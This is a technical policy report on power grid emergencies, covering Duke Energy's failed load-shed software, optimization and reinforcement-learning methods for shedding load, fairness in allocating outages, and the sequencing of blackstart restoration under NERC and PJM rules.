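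Restoring circuits by hand was slow partly because high winds had damaged some lines the day before. According to NC Policy Watch, operators had to identify those circuits and make sure crews had repaired them before turning them back on. Duke first told customers to expect power in 15 minutes, then in 30 to 60, and finally by the end of the day. One Charlotte mother, whose daughter depends on medical equipment with a battery backup, told WSOC-TV that she had needed to know whether to go somewhere else (*Last Christmas Eve, Duke Energy turned off power to 500,000*).

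### Why the tool failed

Duke had used the tool since 2017 and had tested it on 12 December, less than two weeks before the storm. It ran those tests in a simulated environment because testing on live circuits would have cut off customers. The tests involved less load than Duke shed on the 24th. They also did not expose problems that a software update had caused between the tool and other Duke programs it depended on.

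Duke's decision not to test on live circuits is easy to defend, but the small size of its simulated tests is hard to justify, because even a 1,000-megawatt simulated outage cuts off no customers. Duke could have simulated several hours of full-scale rotation, including closing circuits, on a copy of its control software. That test might still have missed the conflict if the copy had lacked the latest update.

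Duke has since patched the tool and tested the patch, again in simulation. The South Carolina report recommended a chart of which programs depend on which, so that staff know what to retest after an update. WSOC-TV reported that Duke had committed to 101 corrective actions after the storm, starting with fixing and testing the outage software. In January 2026 a Duke spokesperson told Axios (*How Duke Energy plans to keep outages from happening*) that the company's changes included improved grid software and that rotating outages remained "a tool in the toolbox". That month Duke sought federal emergency authority for Winter Storm Fern. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-05* (2026) lists the steps Duke expected to take to manage the shortage, including a 5 percent voltage reduction and cuts in electricity use by large customers.

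The Rotational Load Shed tool was conventional automation that worked through a list by fixed rules, so its failure is not evidence that a machine learning tool would choose circuits badly. But a machine learning tool would send its commands through the same control systems, and an update could break that connection just as easily.

Duke's operators could switch the tool off. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), lists manual takeover among six attributes a tool needs before control room staff will accept it. It also describes some high-impact tasks as so rare that a person may never perform them in a career. Rotating hundreds of circuits by hand is probably one of them, and staff get even less practice at it when their utility relies on software.

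### Computing how much to shed and where

A person gave Duke's tool its load-shedding target. Researchers have developed methods that calculate both the target and the best places to shed load.

In its simplest version, allocating an outage means choosing which loads to disconnect. *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024) defines this problem as finding the set of loads with the smallest total that still covers a given loss of power. If the grid has lost 75 megawatts and the available loads are 30, 50 and 70 megawatts, the answer is to disconnect the 30 and the 50. This formulation ignores the lines between the loads, which can change the answer.

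Suppose town A has a 100-megawatt power plant and 60 megawatts of demand. Town B has 80 megawatts of demand and no plant, and the line between them can carry 30. The overall shortage is 40 megawatts, but shedding 20 in each town would leave B needing 60 over a line that can carry 30. The only workable answer that spares A is to shed 50 megawatts in B, even though the plant then runs below full output. An optimization model finds this by choosing the shed load s, generation g and line flows f together:

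minimize Σ cᵢ · sᵢ

subject to

gᵢ + (net flow into i) = dᵢ − sᵢ, at every location i

0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ dᵢ and 0 ≤ gᵢ ≤ Gᵢ, at every location i

−Fₖ ≤ fₖ ≤ Fₖ, on every line k

Here d is demand, G is the most a plant can produce, F is a line's limit, and c is the cost assigned to each megawatt of lost load. The first line is the objective function, the quantity to minimize, and the other lines are constraints. In a network with loops, further equations make the flows follow the laws of physics. A common simplification, the "DC" model, makes those equations linear by ignoring voltage differences, so a computer can solve the problem quickly even for a large grid.

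*Fast Reassessment of Prolonged Electricity Shortages under Shared Fuel Interruptions* (2026) uses a DC model to calculate the least load shed in each hour of simulated years on a standard test grid. It is a planning study, so nobody has to act on its results within minutes. *Resilient Coalition Formation with Proactive Scheduling and Outage Management for Energy Management* (2026) plans several time steps ahead for groups of users that have lost their connection to the main grid. Its objective sums the costs of shed load and wasted generation, plus a small penalty on battery charging. Every megawatt of shed load has the same cost, whoever loses it. A utility could assign a higher cost to a hospital's circuit or add a term for fairness, but a person would have to choose the numbers.

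The DC simplification can also hide a reason to shed load. *AC-OPF Feasibility Analysis and Sensitivity-Guided Capacitor Placement in a High-PV Islanded Microgrid* (2026) uses the full equations, including voltage, for a small grid running on its own. To relieve voltage stress over 47 hours, the optimizer shed 16.07 of 87.81 megawatts, about 18 percent. With extra capacitors in the model, which help control voltage, the optimizer served all the load. An optimizer can choose only among the options someone put in the model, and an operator can't install capacitors during an emergency.

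Rotation needs a time dimension. Let xᵢₜ be 1 if circuit i is off in period t and 0 if it is on, and let pᵢₜ be its load. The plan must satisfy

Σᵢ pᵢₜ · xᵢₜ ≥ Sₜ, in every period t

xᵢₜ + xᵢ,ₜ₊₁ ≤ 1, for every circuit i and period t

where Sₜ is the amount to shed. The second condition prevents any circuit from being off for two periods in a row. With a steady load, no plan can meet both conditions for an order above half of what the eligible circuits carry. The software can report this at once, but someone must still decide which condition to give up.

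### Control within seconds

A rotation tool or an optimizer works over minutes, so an operator has time to read its proposal and reject it. Some emergencies are too fast for that. On a hot day, a short circuit can stall air conditioner motors, which then hold the voltage down for several seconds after the fault has cleared. Utilities traditionally rely on undervoltage relays with fixed settings to shed load in this situation.

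Researchers have tried to replace the fixed settings with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error in a simulator. PNNL had a project on this called HADREC, short for High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control. In *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the software receives the voltage at monitored points and the percentage of load still connected at the points it controls. It then decides how much more to disconnect. A typical reward for training such a controller is

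reward = −a · (voltage shortfall) − b · (load shed)

The designer chooses a and b. The trained controller sheds load too readily if b is too small and lets the voltage stay low if b is too large. The designer therefore judges, months before the emergency, how much load a faster recovery is worth.

The designer also has to decide how much of the grid each controller covers. *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that separate local controllers can shed load unnecessarily in one area and leave voltage too low in another. A central controller avoids this but needs measurements from many places within moments of a fault. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) addresses safety with a barrier function, a penalty that grows without limit as the system nears a forbidden state,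 such as a dangerously low voltage. The penalty discourages the policy from entering such states in training but does not by itself guarantee safe behavior in conditions the simulator never produced.

Fast control can also adapt without learning. Adaptive underfrequency schemes can estimate the shortfall from how fast frequency falls and shed load to match. The estimate is proportional to H, a measure of the energy stored in the spinning rotors. If a scheme assumes H is 4 seconds when it is 3 because fewer heavy rotors are running, it sheds a third too much load. *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) addresses another source of error, which is that many loads draw less power when voltage drops.

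There is a good case for adapting load shedding to grid conditions. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) simulated two attacks on a standard test grid with 14 buses, or connection points. Disconnecting the same preset load stopped one attack and made the other worse. A fixed list can't be right for both attacks, and an operator would have no time to tell them apart.

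Evidence that learned policies do better than simple rules is less consistent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) trained a policy to stop one failure from causing others. It adjusts generators rather than shedding load, but the comparison is instructive:

| Method | Success rate, 14-bus grid | Success rate, 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 95.5% | 97.8% |
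| Every generator at half output | 85.6% | 97.0% |
| Every generator at full output | 93.3% | 8.4% |
| Random output | 52.0% | 51.7% |

The learned policy performed best on both grids, and no single simple rule did well on both. But on the larger grid, the policy beat the half-output rule by only 0.8 percentage points. The study scored the policy over 1,000 runs, and if it scored the rule over the same number, chance alone could easily produce a gap that small. Even the larger grid is tiny compared with a real interconnection, which has tens of thousands of buses.

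### Testing a learned policy

A learned policy may also face conditions outside its training. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) keeps a trained policy unchanged and makes the load more uncertain than in training. Instead of retraining the policy, the method gives it a corrected estimate of the load. In a separate example with a simple hand-written rule, better load estimates alone kept the simulated grid running substantially longer. Utilities that don't know how much load each circuit carries might therefore gain more from better measurements than from a more advanced controller.

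Random tests can miss the worst cases. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) studied neural networks that decide which power lines to switch off, a choice that can force load shedding. It compared random sampling with an optimizer that searched for the demand pattern causing the most shedding, with each load free to vary by up to 25 percent in either direction. The optimizer found a pattern that caused more shedding in all 12 cases. The worst patterns were also hard to guess, since some combined higher demand for real power with lower demand for reactive power, which supports voltage.

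A search like this tests a policy's choices, but it would not have caught the conflict between Duke's programs. To find that kind of conflict, a utility has to run the complete control software at full scale, with its latest updates. Its staff also need to practice rotating the circuits by hand, because even a well-tested tool can stop responding.

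## Fairness in who loses power

A load shedding plan can meet every NERC requirement and still leave one part of a city with most of the outage hours. EOP-011-4, *Emergency Operations*, protects loads that the high-voltage grid needs to keep running. It has no rule for sharing outages fairly among other customers, so a utility could cut power to the same neighborhood in every emergency, and that by itself would not violate the standard. States and utilities have filled part of this gap.

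### What states and utilities add

In Texas, hospitals, police departments and water treatment plants can qualify for critical status, according to E&E News' *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*. Households that depend on medical equipment can also register, but registration protects them much less. Energy Texas' *Recent Notices* warns these customers that they "are not excluded from controlled outages" and should have a backup plan. Utilities cut power to whole circuits, so a utility can't spare every registered patient if they live on most of its circuits.

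Texas Public Radio (2021) reported that CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, sorts its roughly 600 circuits into three groups. One group helps manage frequency, and another serves critical loads such as military bases, hospitals and fire stations. Most of the February 2021 outages were on circuits in the third group.

Rotation is supposed to spread the burden within that remaining group. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that the Texas outages were meant to last 45 minutes at a time. A bill in the Texas Legislature, *H.B. 2786* (2021), proposed limiting outages to 24 hours, or 12 in an extreme weather emergency. It also let the state commission allow longer outages where a utility needed them to supply critical customers. That exception would have covered much of what happened in Austin, where the utility had no other circuits left to cut. A time limit can make a utility rotate outages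 more often only if the utility has other circuits available.

Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told E&E News that rolling blackouts had no explicit equity standards. Oncor, the largest utility in the Texas load shed, said it had allocated outages based only on critical infrastructure and engineering considerations, an approach Slocum objected to.

### How a hospital protects its neighbors

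Exempting a hospital's circuit also spares the homes and shops on it, so customers on other circuits bear more of the outages. In *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021), energy consultant Alison Silverstein described the spared neighbors as "essentially freeloading", though they had no say in the matter. San Antonio Report explained that some San Antonio customers who did not live near any critical site also kept their power because the utility kept their circuits on to protect grid frequency.

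Skibell and Lee obtained Austin Energy's outage counts by ZIP code for the morning of 16 February. Downtown, 8 percent of customers had lost power, compared with 62 to 77 percent in two neighboring East Austin ZIP codes that were historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents. City leaders traced East Austin's shortage of critical facilities to segregation, including a 1928 plan that created a "Negro District" east of downtown. A utility can therefore reproduce the pattern of segregation even if its list of facilities to keep powered mentions only hospitals and fire stations.

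But wealthy suburbs at the edge of the city also lost power under the same list, and some had outage rates of 89 to 100 percent. Skibell and Lee found no statistically significant correlation between income and outages across Austin Energy's territory. More than half of customers also lost power in some ZIP codes with hospitals, which could happen because a ZIP code contains many circuits.

Smaller circuits would reduce the problem. After the storm, KUT's *Austin Energy says it's trying to better target who gets power shut* (2021) reported that the utility had cut power to more people than necessary. Energy Innovation's *Lessons from the Texas Big Freeze* likewise blamed procedures that were not granular enough.

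### Who lost power in Texas

The broadest study, *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah et al., 2023), used satellite images of light at night. It compared four storm nights with a baseline from the previous 13 months, in squares about 450 meters wide, and treated a sharp drop in brightness as an outage. It then matched the results to census block groups, which in Texas typically have fewer than 2,000 people. In areas with the highest minority shares, 33 percent of people lost power, compared with 18 to 19 percent in predominantly white areas. The share who lost power differed little by income, ranging from 22 to 24 percent across fifths of the population.

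An earlier version of the analysis, published by The Rockefeller Foundation in 2021, put the racial gap at 47 percent against 10 or 11 percent. The ratio fell from more than four in that version to less than two in the later one, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers process the images. The satellite passes once a night, and clouds hid a fifth of the squares on all four nights. When checked against voltage sensors around Houston, the method missed about a quarter of the areas with outages.

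Shah et al. also tested whether critical facilities explain the disparity. A block group with at least one critical facility had 16 percent lower odds of an outage, which would turn a 33 percent chance into about 29 percent. That difference is too small to explain the gap. But the estimate probably understates the effect of sharing a circuit with a hospital, because circuits don't follow census boundaries. A hospital can share a circuit with homes a mile away but not with those across the street.

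Part of the racial gap seems to come from differences between counties. The estimated effect of minority share changed substantially when Shah et al. compared only areas within the same county, and their map of Harris County, which includes Houston, showed no clear pattern. Differences between counties could come from failed equipment or from how much load each utility was ordered to shed, rather than from how a utility chose among its own neighborhoods.

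A household survey also found a racial gap. In *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages*, Grineski, Collins and colleagues (2023) analyzed telephone interviews with 753 households in eight metropolitan areas. After adjustment for income, housing and other factors, their model predicted 58.6 hours without power for Black householders and 34.8 for white householders. Neither income nor being Hispanic had a significant effect. The sample included only 81 Black householders, and respondents were recalling a storm from five months earlier. Grineski and colleagues also cite an internet survey that found minimal racial differences in duration but did not test them statistically.

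Two studies of Harris County disagree about whether the 2021 winter storm hit poorer areas harder. *Understanding the disparate impacts of the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared satellite images from about 1 a.m. on 7 and 16 February across 781 census tracts. The richest fifth of tracts lost about 13 percent of their light, more than some of the poorer groups, and there was no significant difference by race. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* used mobile phone activity instead and found that the storm hit low-income and ethnic minority groups disproportionately hard. Neither satellite images nor phone activity measures household outages directly. A single image misses outages at other hours, and phone activity can drop because the owner has left town.

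These studies give moderate evidence of a racial disparity across the state and little evidence of a consistent disparity by income. They don't show that utilities treated similar circuits differently because of who lived there, since none separates ordered outages from storm damage on each circuit. Utilities could settle much of this by publishing their switching records. Oncor's chief executive told lawmakers that outages in Dallas had been roughly even between the historically Black south side and the historically white north side, but the company had no ZIP code breakdown to check this against.

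### Measuring fairness

Even with perfect records, people could disagree about whether a schedule was fair. Let hᵢ be the hours each household in neighborhood i spends without power, nᵢ its number of households, dᵢ its demand and sᵢ the megawatts it sheds on average. Some candidate measures, all better when smaller, are:

- Equal hours off: max hᵢ − min hᵢ
- Equal share of demand: max (sᵢ / dᵢ) − min (sᵢ / dᵢ)
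- Equal megawatts: max sᵢ − min sᵢ
- The worst-off group's loss: max hᵢ
- Harm weighted by vulnerability: Σ wᵢ · nᵢ · hᵢ

The weight wᵢ is a judgment about how much an hour without power harms a household in neighborhood i.

Suppose two neighborhoods, Hillside and Riverside, each have 10,000 households. Hillside's large homes draw 6 kilowatts each, or 60 megawatts in total, while Riverside's draw 3 kilowatts each, or 30 megawatts. The utility must shed 18 megawatts for ten hours, and each neighborhood has enough circuits to rotate the outages. Riverside has more old people and poorly insulated homes, so an official gives it a weight of 3 and Hillside a weight of 1.

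| Schedule | Hours off, Hillside | Hours off, Riverside | Gap in hours | Gap in megawatts | Worst-off group's hours | Weighted household-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hours for all | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 80,000 |
| Same megawatts from each | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 105,000 |
| Hillside only | 3 | 0 | 3 | 18 | 3 | 30,000 |

All three schedules shed the same amount of power, and each is best by at least one measure. Equal shares of demand give the same answer as equal hours here, because every home takes turns. The two rules would differ if Riverside had a factory that could shut down and cover the neighborhood's share while the homes stayed on. ERCOT's fixed percentages work roughly like an equal-share rule among utilities, but they don't govern how a utility spreads the hours among its customers.

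The Hillside-only schedule would have the fewest household-hours even if both weights were 1, because cutting one Hillside home saves as much power as cutting two in Riverside. If Hillside's demand is high because its residents depend on electric heat, its weight should perhaps be higher too. If Hillside's weight were more than twice Riverside's, cutting only Riverside would minimize the weighted harm.

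### What fairness costs

*Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) points out that a program designed to minimize power lost in the wires, without regard to fairness, tends to cut off power to customers at remote points of the network because serving them wastes more energy. The paper adds an equity constraint to a model that uses the full power flow equations.

Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, set out several ways to do this. The optimizer can minimize the largest loss at any location instead of the total, or it can minimize the total subject to a minimum level of fairness. For the second method they use the constraint

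(1 − ε + ε√n) · √(Σ sᵢ²) ≤ Σ sᵢ

where n is the number of locations and the user chooses ε between 0 and 1. At 0 the constraint has no effect, and at 1 every location must shed the same number of megawatts. They measure the cost as the "price of fairness":

(total shed with fairness − minimum total shed) / minimum total shed

Sundar and colleagues proved that the price of fairness cannot fall as the required level of fairness, ε, rises, and that if no schedule satisfies one value of ε, none satisfies a higher one. A regulator could therefore require a level of fairness that no schedule for the damaged grid can meet.

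Requiring equal shares can increase the total loss without helping anyone. In the earlier example of two towns joined by a 30-megawatt line, town B must lose 50 of its 80 megawatts of demand, or 62.5 percent, whatever happens in town A. An equal-shares rule would make A shed 37.5 of its 60 megawatts as well, a price of fairness of 75 percent. A rule that minimizes the worst-off town's loss first, and then the total loss, would not make A shed any load. That rule is better wherever a line limit causes the shortage.

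Making rotating outages fairer can increase disruption rather than the megawatts cut. *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018) compared outage schedules for zones of a utility. Giving each zone an equal number of one-hour outages produced a total outage cost, in the model's units, 29 percent higher than that of the optimal schedule. The result depends on the costs the modelers assigned to each outage. A regulator might reasonably accept that increase for a rule customers can understand and check.

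Fairness measures can also account for earlier outages. *Sharing the Load* (2022) plans day by day which lines to switch off to prevent wildfires, and adjusts its fairness measure for customers who have already lost power. A parameter β sets how much weight the operator gives to fairness relative to total load shed. According to the paper, enforcing fairness may also raise the risk of starting a fire, which could harm people outside the outage as well.

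Utilities can use smart meters to reduce demand without cutting off power to homes. *Smart Power Limits* (Reguant and Wagner, 2026) simulates hourly caps using data from nearly 1.3 million Spanish households. With a cap of 1.5 kilowatt-hours, a utility would have to select nine times as many households as in an equivalent blackout, but fewer would have to cut back than in the blackout, because most use less than the cap. Applied to every household, that cap could replace a blackout of at most about 13 percent of household demand. A lower cap would save more power but require more households to cut back.

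Who bears the cap depends on its form. A single cap for everyone fell mainly on richer households, which use more power, though electric heating in poorer homes could reverse this at high caps. Caps proportional to each home's contracted maximum fell more on poorer households, which tend to contract for little more than they need. Texas could not have used such caps in 2021. Joshua Rhodes, a grid researcher, told Skibell and Lee that the state's smart meter systems could handle only a couple of thousand shut-off requests a day.

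### Data centers and households

One large data center can use as much power as a town. In the New Orleans outage of May 2025, orders to shed 600 megawatts cut off about 100,000 customers. At that rate, a 300-megawatt data center uses as much power as about 50,000 customers. Many data centers have backup generators, and few homes do. This is a strong argument for cutting data centers first, particularly in dangerous heat or cold.

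Texas partly accepted it in Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025. Customers with demand of at least 75 megawatts that connect after the end of 2025 must have arrangements, including any necessary equipment, that let the utility curtail them during firm load shedding. The law makes exceptions for critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities. Utilities can therefore cut a new data center before homes, but the law does not by itself require them to cut every data center before the first home.

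PJM has approached the question through planning. In 2025 it proposed a class of large loads that it would not buy generating capacity for and could curtail before other customers in a shortage. Data center companies objected to being singled out, and PJM dropped the mandatory version. In January 2026 its board backed a plan under which new large loads that don't bring their own generation would face earlier curtailment. EOP-011-4 would not prevent this, but the local utilities that shed load would have to include the same priority order in their plans.

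Data center owners have some good arguments against a blanket rule. A data center may support hospitals or emergency services, and its owner may have paid for the same firm service as other customers. Backup generators can fail or run out of fuel. Cutting a data center also does not relieve an overloaded line on the other side of the region.

Disconnecting a very large load can also cause problems. Utility Dive's *Reliability* reports that NERC issued its highest-level alert in May 2026 after data centers had unexpectedly dropped off the grid or rapidly changed their demand. Operators can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a gradual reduction. The best rule is probably to curtail data centers first where doing so would relieve the shortage, exempt the parts that support essential services, and require owners to prove that their backup systems work.

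### Who should make the choice

An operator knows which lines are overloaded and which circuits have already been off, so an operator who decides what is fair can account for conditions that no rule anticipated. But an operator with ten minutes to shed load cannot weigh the claims of two neighborhoods carefully, and operators on different shifts might weigh them differently. Operators also have no public mandate to decide that an hour without heat matters more in one neighborhood than in another.

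A state commission is the best place to choose the measure of fairness and decide whether data centers lose power first, because it can hold hearings, publish the weights and answer to elected officials. But it is removed from the emergency, so a fixed limit it sets on outage hours may be impossible to meet. Well-organized customers may also win exemptions that lengthen everyone else's outages. Regulators should specify which rules take priority when a utility can't satisfy them all.

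Software can apply the chosen measure consistently and calculate its trade-offs before an emergency. But if a utility leaves the choice to the designer, a value judgment can be mistaken for a technical setting. Minimizing line losses, for example, can cut power to some customers more than others, even though it looks neutral. Rather than choose the weights alone, a designer should give the regulator several schedules, with the hours off and total load shed for each. The operator still needs authority to depart from the chosen schedule when following it would endanger the grid, and should record the reason so that the regulator can review it.

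## Sequencing decisions in a transmission operator's restoration plan

If load shedding fails and part of the grid collapses, operators have to rebuild it from the few generators that can start on their own. Most power plants need electricity from outside to run their pumps, fans and fuel systems before they can produce any. A transmission operator therefore has to decide which plants to start, which lines to energize and which customers to reconnect, in an order that keeps a small, fragile grid running. Under Requirement R1 of EOP-005-3, its restoration plan must have nine parts:

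| Part | What the plan must contain | Form | What remains to decide in a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Strategies that fit the reliability coordinator's own | Strategies | Which strategy suits the grid that survived |
| 1.2 | How the operator will meet its agreements on power for nuclear plants | Description | What has to wait meanwhile |
| 1.3 | How to reconnect with other transmission operators | Procedures | Little, since the reliability coordinator directs this |
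| 1.4 | Each blackstart resource, with its location, capacity and type | List | Which of them to rely on |
| 1.5 | Cranking paths and the first switching steps | List | Which paths are usable |
| 1.6 | Acceptable voltage and frequency limits | Limits | How close to the limits to run |
| 1.7 | How to reconnect restored areas within the operator's own system | Operating Process | When the areas are ready |
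| 1.8 | How to restore the loads that the system itself needs | Operating Process | Which loads, in what order and in what amounts |
| 1.9 | How to hand operations back to the balancing authority | Operating Process | When the grid meets the coordinator's criteria |

The three Operating Processes in Parts 1.7 to 1.9 leave the operator to choose among written options. Part 1.8 covers the order in which power plants receive starting power, as well as customers, because its examples of loads include "units to be restarted".

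### Finding out what still works

Planners usually write restoration plans for the worst case, a total blackout with no help from neighbors. A real blackout may leave some areas energized, and nobody can predict which ones. PJM (2026), in a proposed revision of its restoration manual, therefore calls its procedures "a general guide".

Operators begin with poor information. According to PJM's *System Restoration* (2020), a set of training slides, the software that normally estimates the state of the whole grid does not work in a blackout. Breaker positions can also mislead. An open breaker may mean a line is damaged, or a relay may have tripped a healthy line as the system collapsed. A closed breaker may connect to equipment that failed after the power went out. Operators can send crews to check, but this takes time, and meanwhile batteries drain and power plants cool.

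They then choose a strategy. If a neighbor still has power, they can energize the main high-voltage lines from its system and work down to the smaller ones, an approach known as "top-down". The restored area is then part of a large, stable grid. Without outside help they must work "bottom-up" from blackstart resources, and PJM describes three ways to do it:

- Several islands at once. Some plants and critical areas get power sooner, and one island can fail without taking down the rest. But small islands are less stable, and the whole restoration takes longer.
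- One core island. It grows steadier and can take larger blocks of load, but distant substations may run out of battery power. If it collapses, operators have to start again.
- A long backbone of transmission lines. Power reaches plants and substations quickly, but high voltage is hard to control.

Operators must also choose how to prepare the dead substations. They can open every breaker, so that energizing a line never reconnects customers by accident. But each operation uses stored energy, such as compressed air or battery charge, that nobody can replace until power returns. Opening only the necessary breakers saves time and energy, but operators must then track exactly where the energized system ends.

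### Starting the next power plant

The blackstart unit first energizes a cranking path, a chain of lines and substations leading to another plant. That plant uses the power to start its equipment, a step engineers call cranking. It then begins to generate, ramps up to its minimum stable output, and can help start other plants or serve customers.

In PJM's training figures, a small combustion turbine can start in about 10 minutes and a large one in up to an hour. A common type of steam unit takes 1 to 20 hours, depending largely on how hot the unit is. A short delay in delivering power can cause a much longer delay in starting a plant, because fuel oil can congeal and a turbine shaft that stops turning can bow as it cools.

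An operator may have to restore a substation's own electricity supply, called "station service", before a larger load elsewhere, because a breaker that no longer works can block the route to the next plant. PJM requires major substations to have at least eight hours of backup power for their controls, but some breakers rely on pressurized gas that needs heating, and they can become inoperable within one to six hours without heat. According to the PJM slides, this can happen in as little as 30 minutes in cold weather.

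Nuclear plants also need a share of the same early power, although they can't help restore customers for at least a day. Their on-site generators can keep a reactor safely shut down, but grid power is more dependable, so operators need to restore it. PJM aims to do this within four hours. A blackstart unit that takes three hours to start would leave only one hour to build the path to the plant, so PJM may require some units to start faster.

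Planners also limit the operator's options years ahead through the blackstart resources they buy. PJM requires blackstart capacity equal to 110 percent of critical load. Critical load is mainly cranking power for plants that can start within four hours when hot, off-site power for nuclear plants, and power for critical gas equipment. The extra 10 percent allows for generator failures and unexpected load. PJM also allocates at least two blackstart resources to each utility zone with critical load, in case damage makes one unreachable.

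### Which unit to start first

Suppose a 100-megawatt blackstart unit can begin cranking one plant immediately and another an hour later. Unit A has a capacity of 200 megawatts and comes online two hours after cranking begins. Unit B has a capacity of 400 megawatts and takes five hours. If we ignore ramping and treat each unit's full capacity as available once it is online, the total available by hour T is

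Σ Pᵢ · max(0, T − sᵢ − dᵢ)

where Pᵢ is a unit's capacity, sᵢ is the hour when its cranking begins, and dᵢ is its start time. The table leaves out the blackstart unit's own output, which is the same in both cases.

| | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A online | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
| Unit B online | Hour 6 | Hour 5 |
| Capacity available, hours 2–3 | 200 MW | 0 |
| Capacity available, hours 3–5 | 200 MW | 200 MW |
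| Capacity available, hours 5–6 | 200 MW | 600 MW |
| Total by hour 4 | 400 MWh | 200 MWh |
| Total by hour 8 | 2,000 MWh | 2,200 MWh |

Starting A first provides more total energy over four hours, but starting B first provides more over eight, with the totals equal at five and a half hours. Both orders provide 600 megawatts from hour 6 onward, so the operator is choosing between 200 extra megawatts in the third hour and 400 extra in the sixth.

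Arithmetic alone can't determine which hour matters more. If a nuclear plant needs power by hour 4, or breakers along the next path are about to fail, the early capacity is probably worth more. If the blackstart unit can meet those needs alone, starting B first gets more capacity online sooner for the customers who are still waiting. PJM gives priority for starting power to hot units that can return within four hours. This would favor A, and it means PJM has in effect chosen the shorter horizon before the blackout happens.

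A small change in the facts can matter more than the choice of horizon. Suppose B is a hot steam unit, and waiting an hour lets it cool enough that it needs eight hours to start instead of five. Starting A first would then provide 1,200 megawatt-hours by hour 8, compared with 2,200 if B started first. To know this, the operator would need a reliable estimate of B's start time from its staff.

### Energizing lines without raising the voltage too far

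A lightly loaded high-voltage line behaves like a capacitor. It produces more reactive power than it uses, and the surplus raises the voltage, particularly at the far end. Generators can absorb some of the surplus, but a small blackstart unit can't absorb much. PJM lists these typical amounts in megavars, the unit of reactive power:

| Line | Megavars produced per mile |
|---|---|
| 138 kV overhead | 0.1 |
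| 230 kV overhead | 0.3 |
| 345 kV overhead | 0.8 |
| 500 kV overhead | 1.7 |
| 230 kV underground cable | 5 to 15 |

A 50-mile overhead line produces about 15 megavars of reactive power at 230 kilovolts and about 85 at 500 kilovolts. One mile of 230-kilovolt underground cable can produce the same amount as 17 to 50 miles of overhead line at that voltage. The shortest cranking path may therefore be a poor choice if it uses underground cable to cross a city.

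Operators can lower the voltage before they energize a line. The reactive power a line produces varies with the square of its voltage, so starting at 475 kilovolts instead of 500 cuts reactive power by about 10 percent. They can also switch in shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and leave capacitors disconnected. PJM keeps its transmission capacitors off until about 40 percent of system load is restored.

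Operators can also connect customers along the way. Engineers call this demand ballast load, and at this stage it serves to steady the voltage and keep generators above their minimum output. Some homes and businesses may get power early simply because of where they connect to the grid.

PJM's rule of thumb for 500-kilovolt lines requires at least 20 megawatts of load and 30 megawatts of generating capacity per mile, plus 600 megawatts of generation nearby. Even if the 600-megawatt condition did not apply, a 100-megawatt blackstart unit would have enough capacity for only about three miles. Restoration therefore usually starts on lower-voltage lines.

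These figures include a large safety margin. In one exercise in PJM's *System Restoration* (2025), a student guide, the operator wants to energize 20 miles of 500-kilovolt line with 350 megawatts of load connected. The rule of thumb requires 400 megawatts, so the operator should not energize the line yet. But where engineers have detailed information about the system, PJM's guideline falls to 3 megawatts of load per mile, or 60 for this line, provided that nearby equipment can absorb 3 megavars per mile. Good studies done beforehand could let an operator energize a line hours earlier. PJM also accepts that a specific situation may justify proceeding without meeting every guideline.

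### How much load to pick up at once

Each block of customers that operators reconnect makes frequency fall until the generators increase their output. A common rule limits each block to 5 percent of the generating capacity online. In the two-unit example, the limit would be 5 megawatts with only the blackstart unit running, 15 with A added, and 35 with all three units.

The limit also restricts how quickly operators can use new capacity. With A and the blackstart unit online, a 15-megawatt pickup every ten minutes would restore 180 megawatts in two hours. The megawatt-hours in the example are therefore the most that customers could receive, and deliveries in the early hours would fall well short of them.

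A pickup within the 5 percent limit can still be too large. Governors, the controls that adjust a generator's output as frequency changes, commonly have a 5 percent "droop". This means that a 5 percent fall in frequency, or 3 hertz, would move the generator from zero to full output. After a pickup of ΔP, frequency settles lower by about

Δf = 60 · R · ΔP / P

where R is the droop, 0.05, and P is the capacity online. The PJM guide gives an island with 1,500 megawatts online and a frequency of 59.9 hertz. The rule allows a pickup of 75 megawatts, which would lower frequency by 0.15 hertz, to 59.75. But the PJM slides tell operators to restore large blocks only if frequency can stay at 59.9 or higher. The operator should first raise frequency to about 60.05, or else reconnect less load. This is also why PJM's acceptable range during restoration, from 59.75 to 61 hertz, leaves more room above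 60 than below it.

The formula gives the frequency at which the island settles, but the frequency can dip lower before the governors respond. If the spinning rotors store enough energy to supply full output for four seconds, a 5 percent pickup initially lowers the frequency by about 0.38 hertz per second. If they store only two seconds' worth, it falls twice as fast. In *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage*, Zou, Nikzad and colleagues (2026) criticize the 5 percent rule for ignoring such differences, which can make it too restrictive in one island and too permissive in another. They propose predicting the lowest frequency for each step and using those predictions to compute the sequence.

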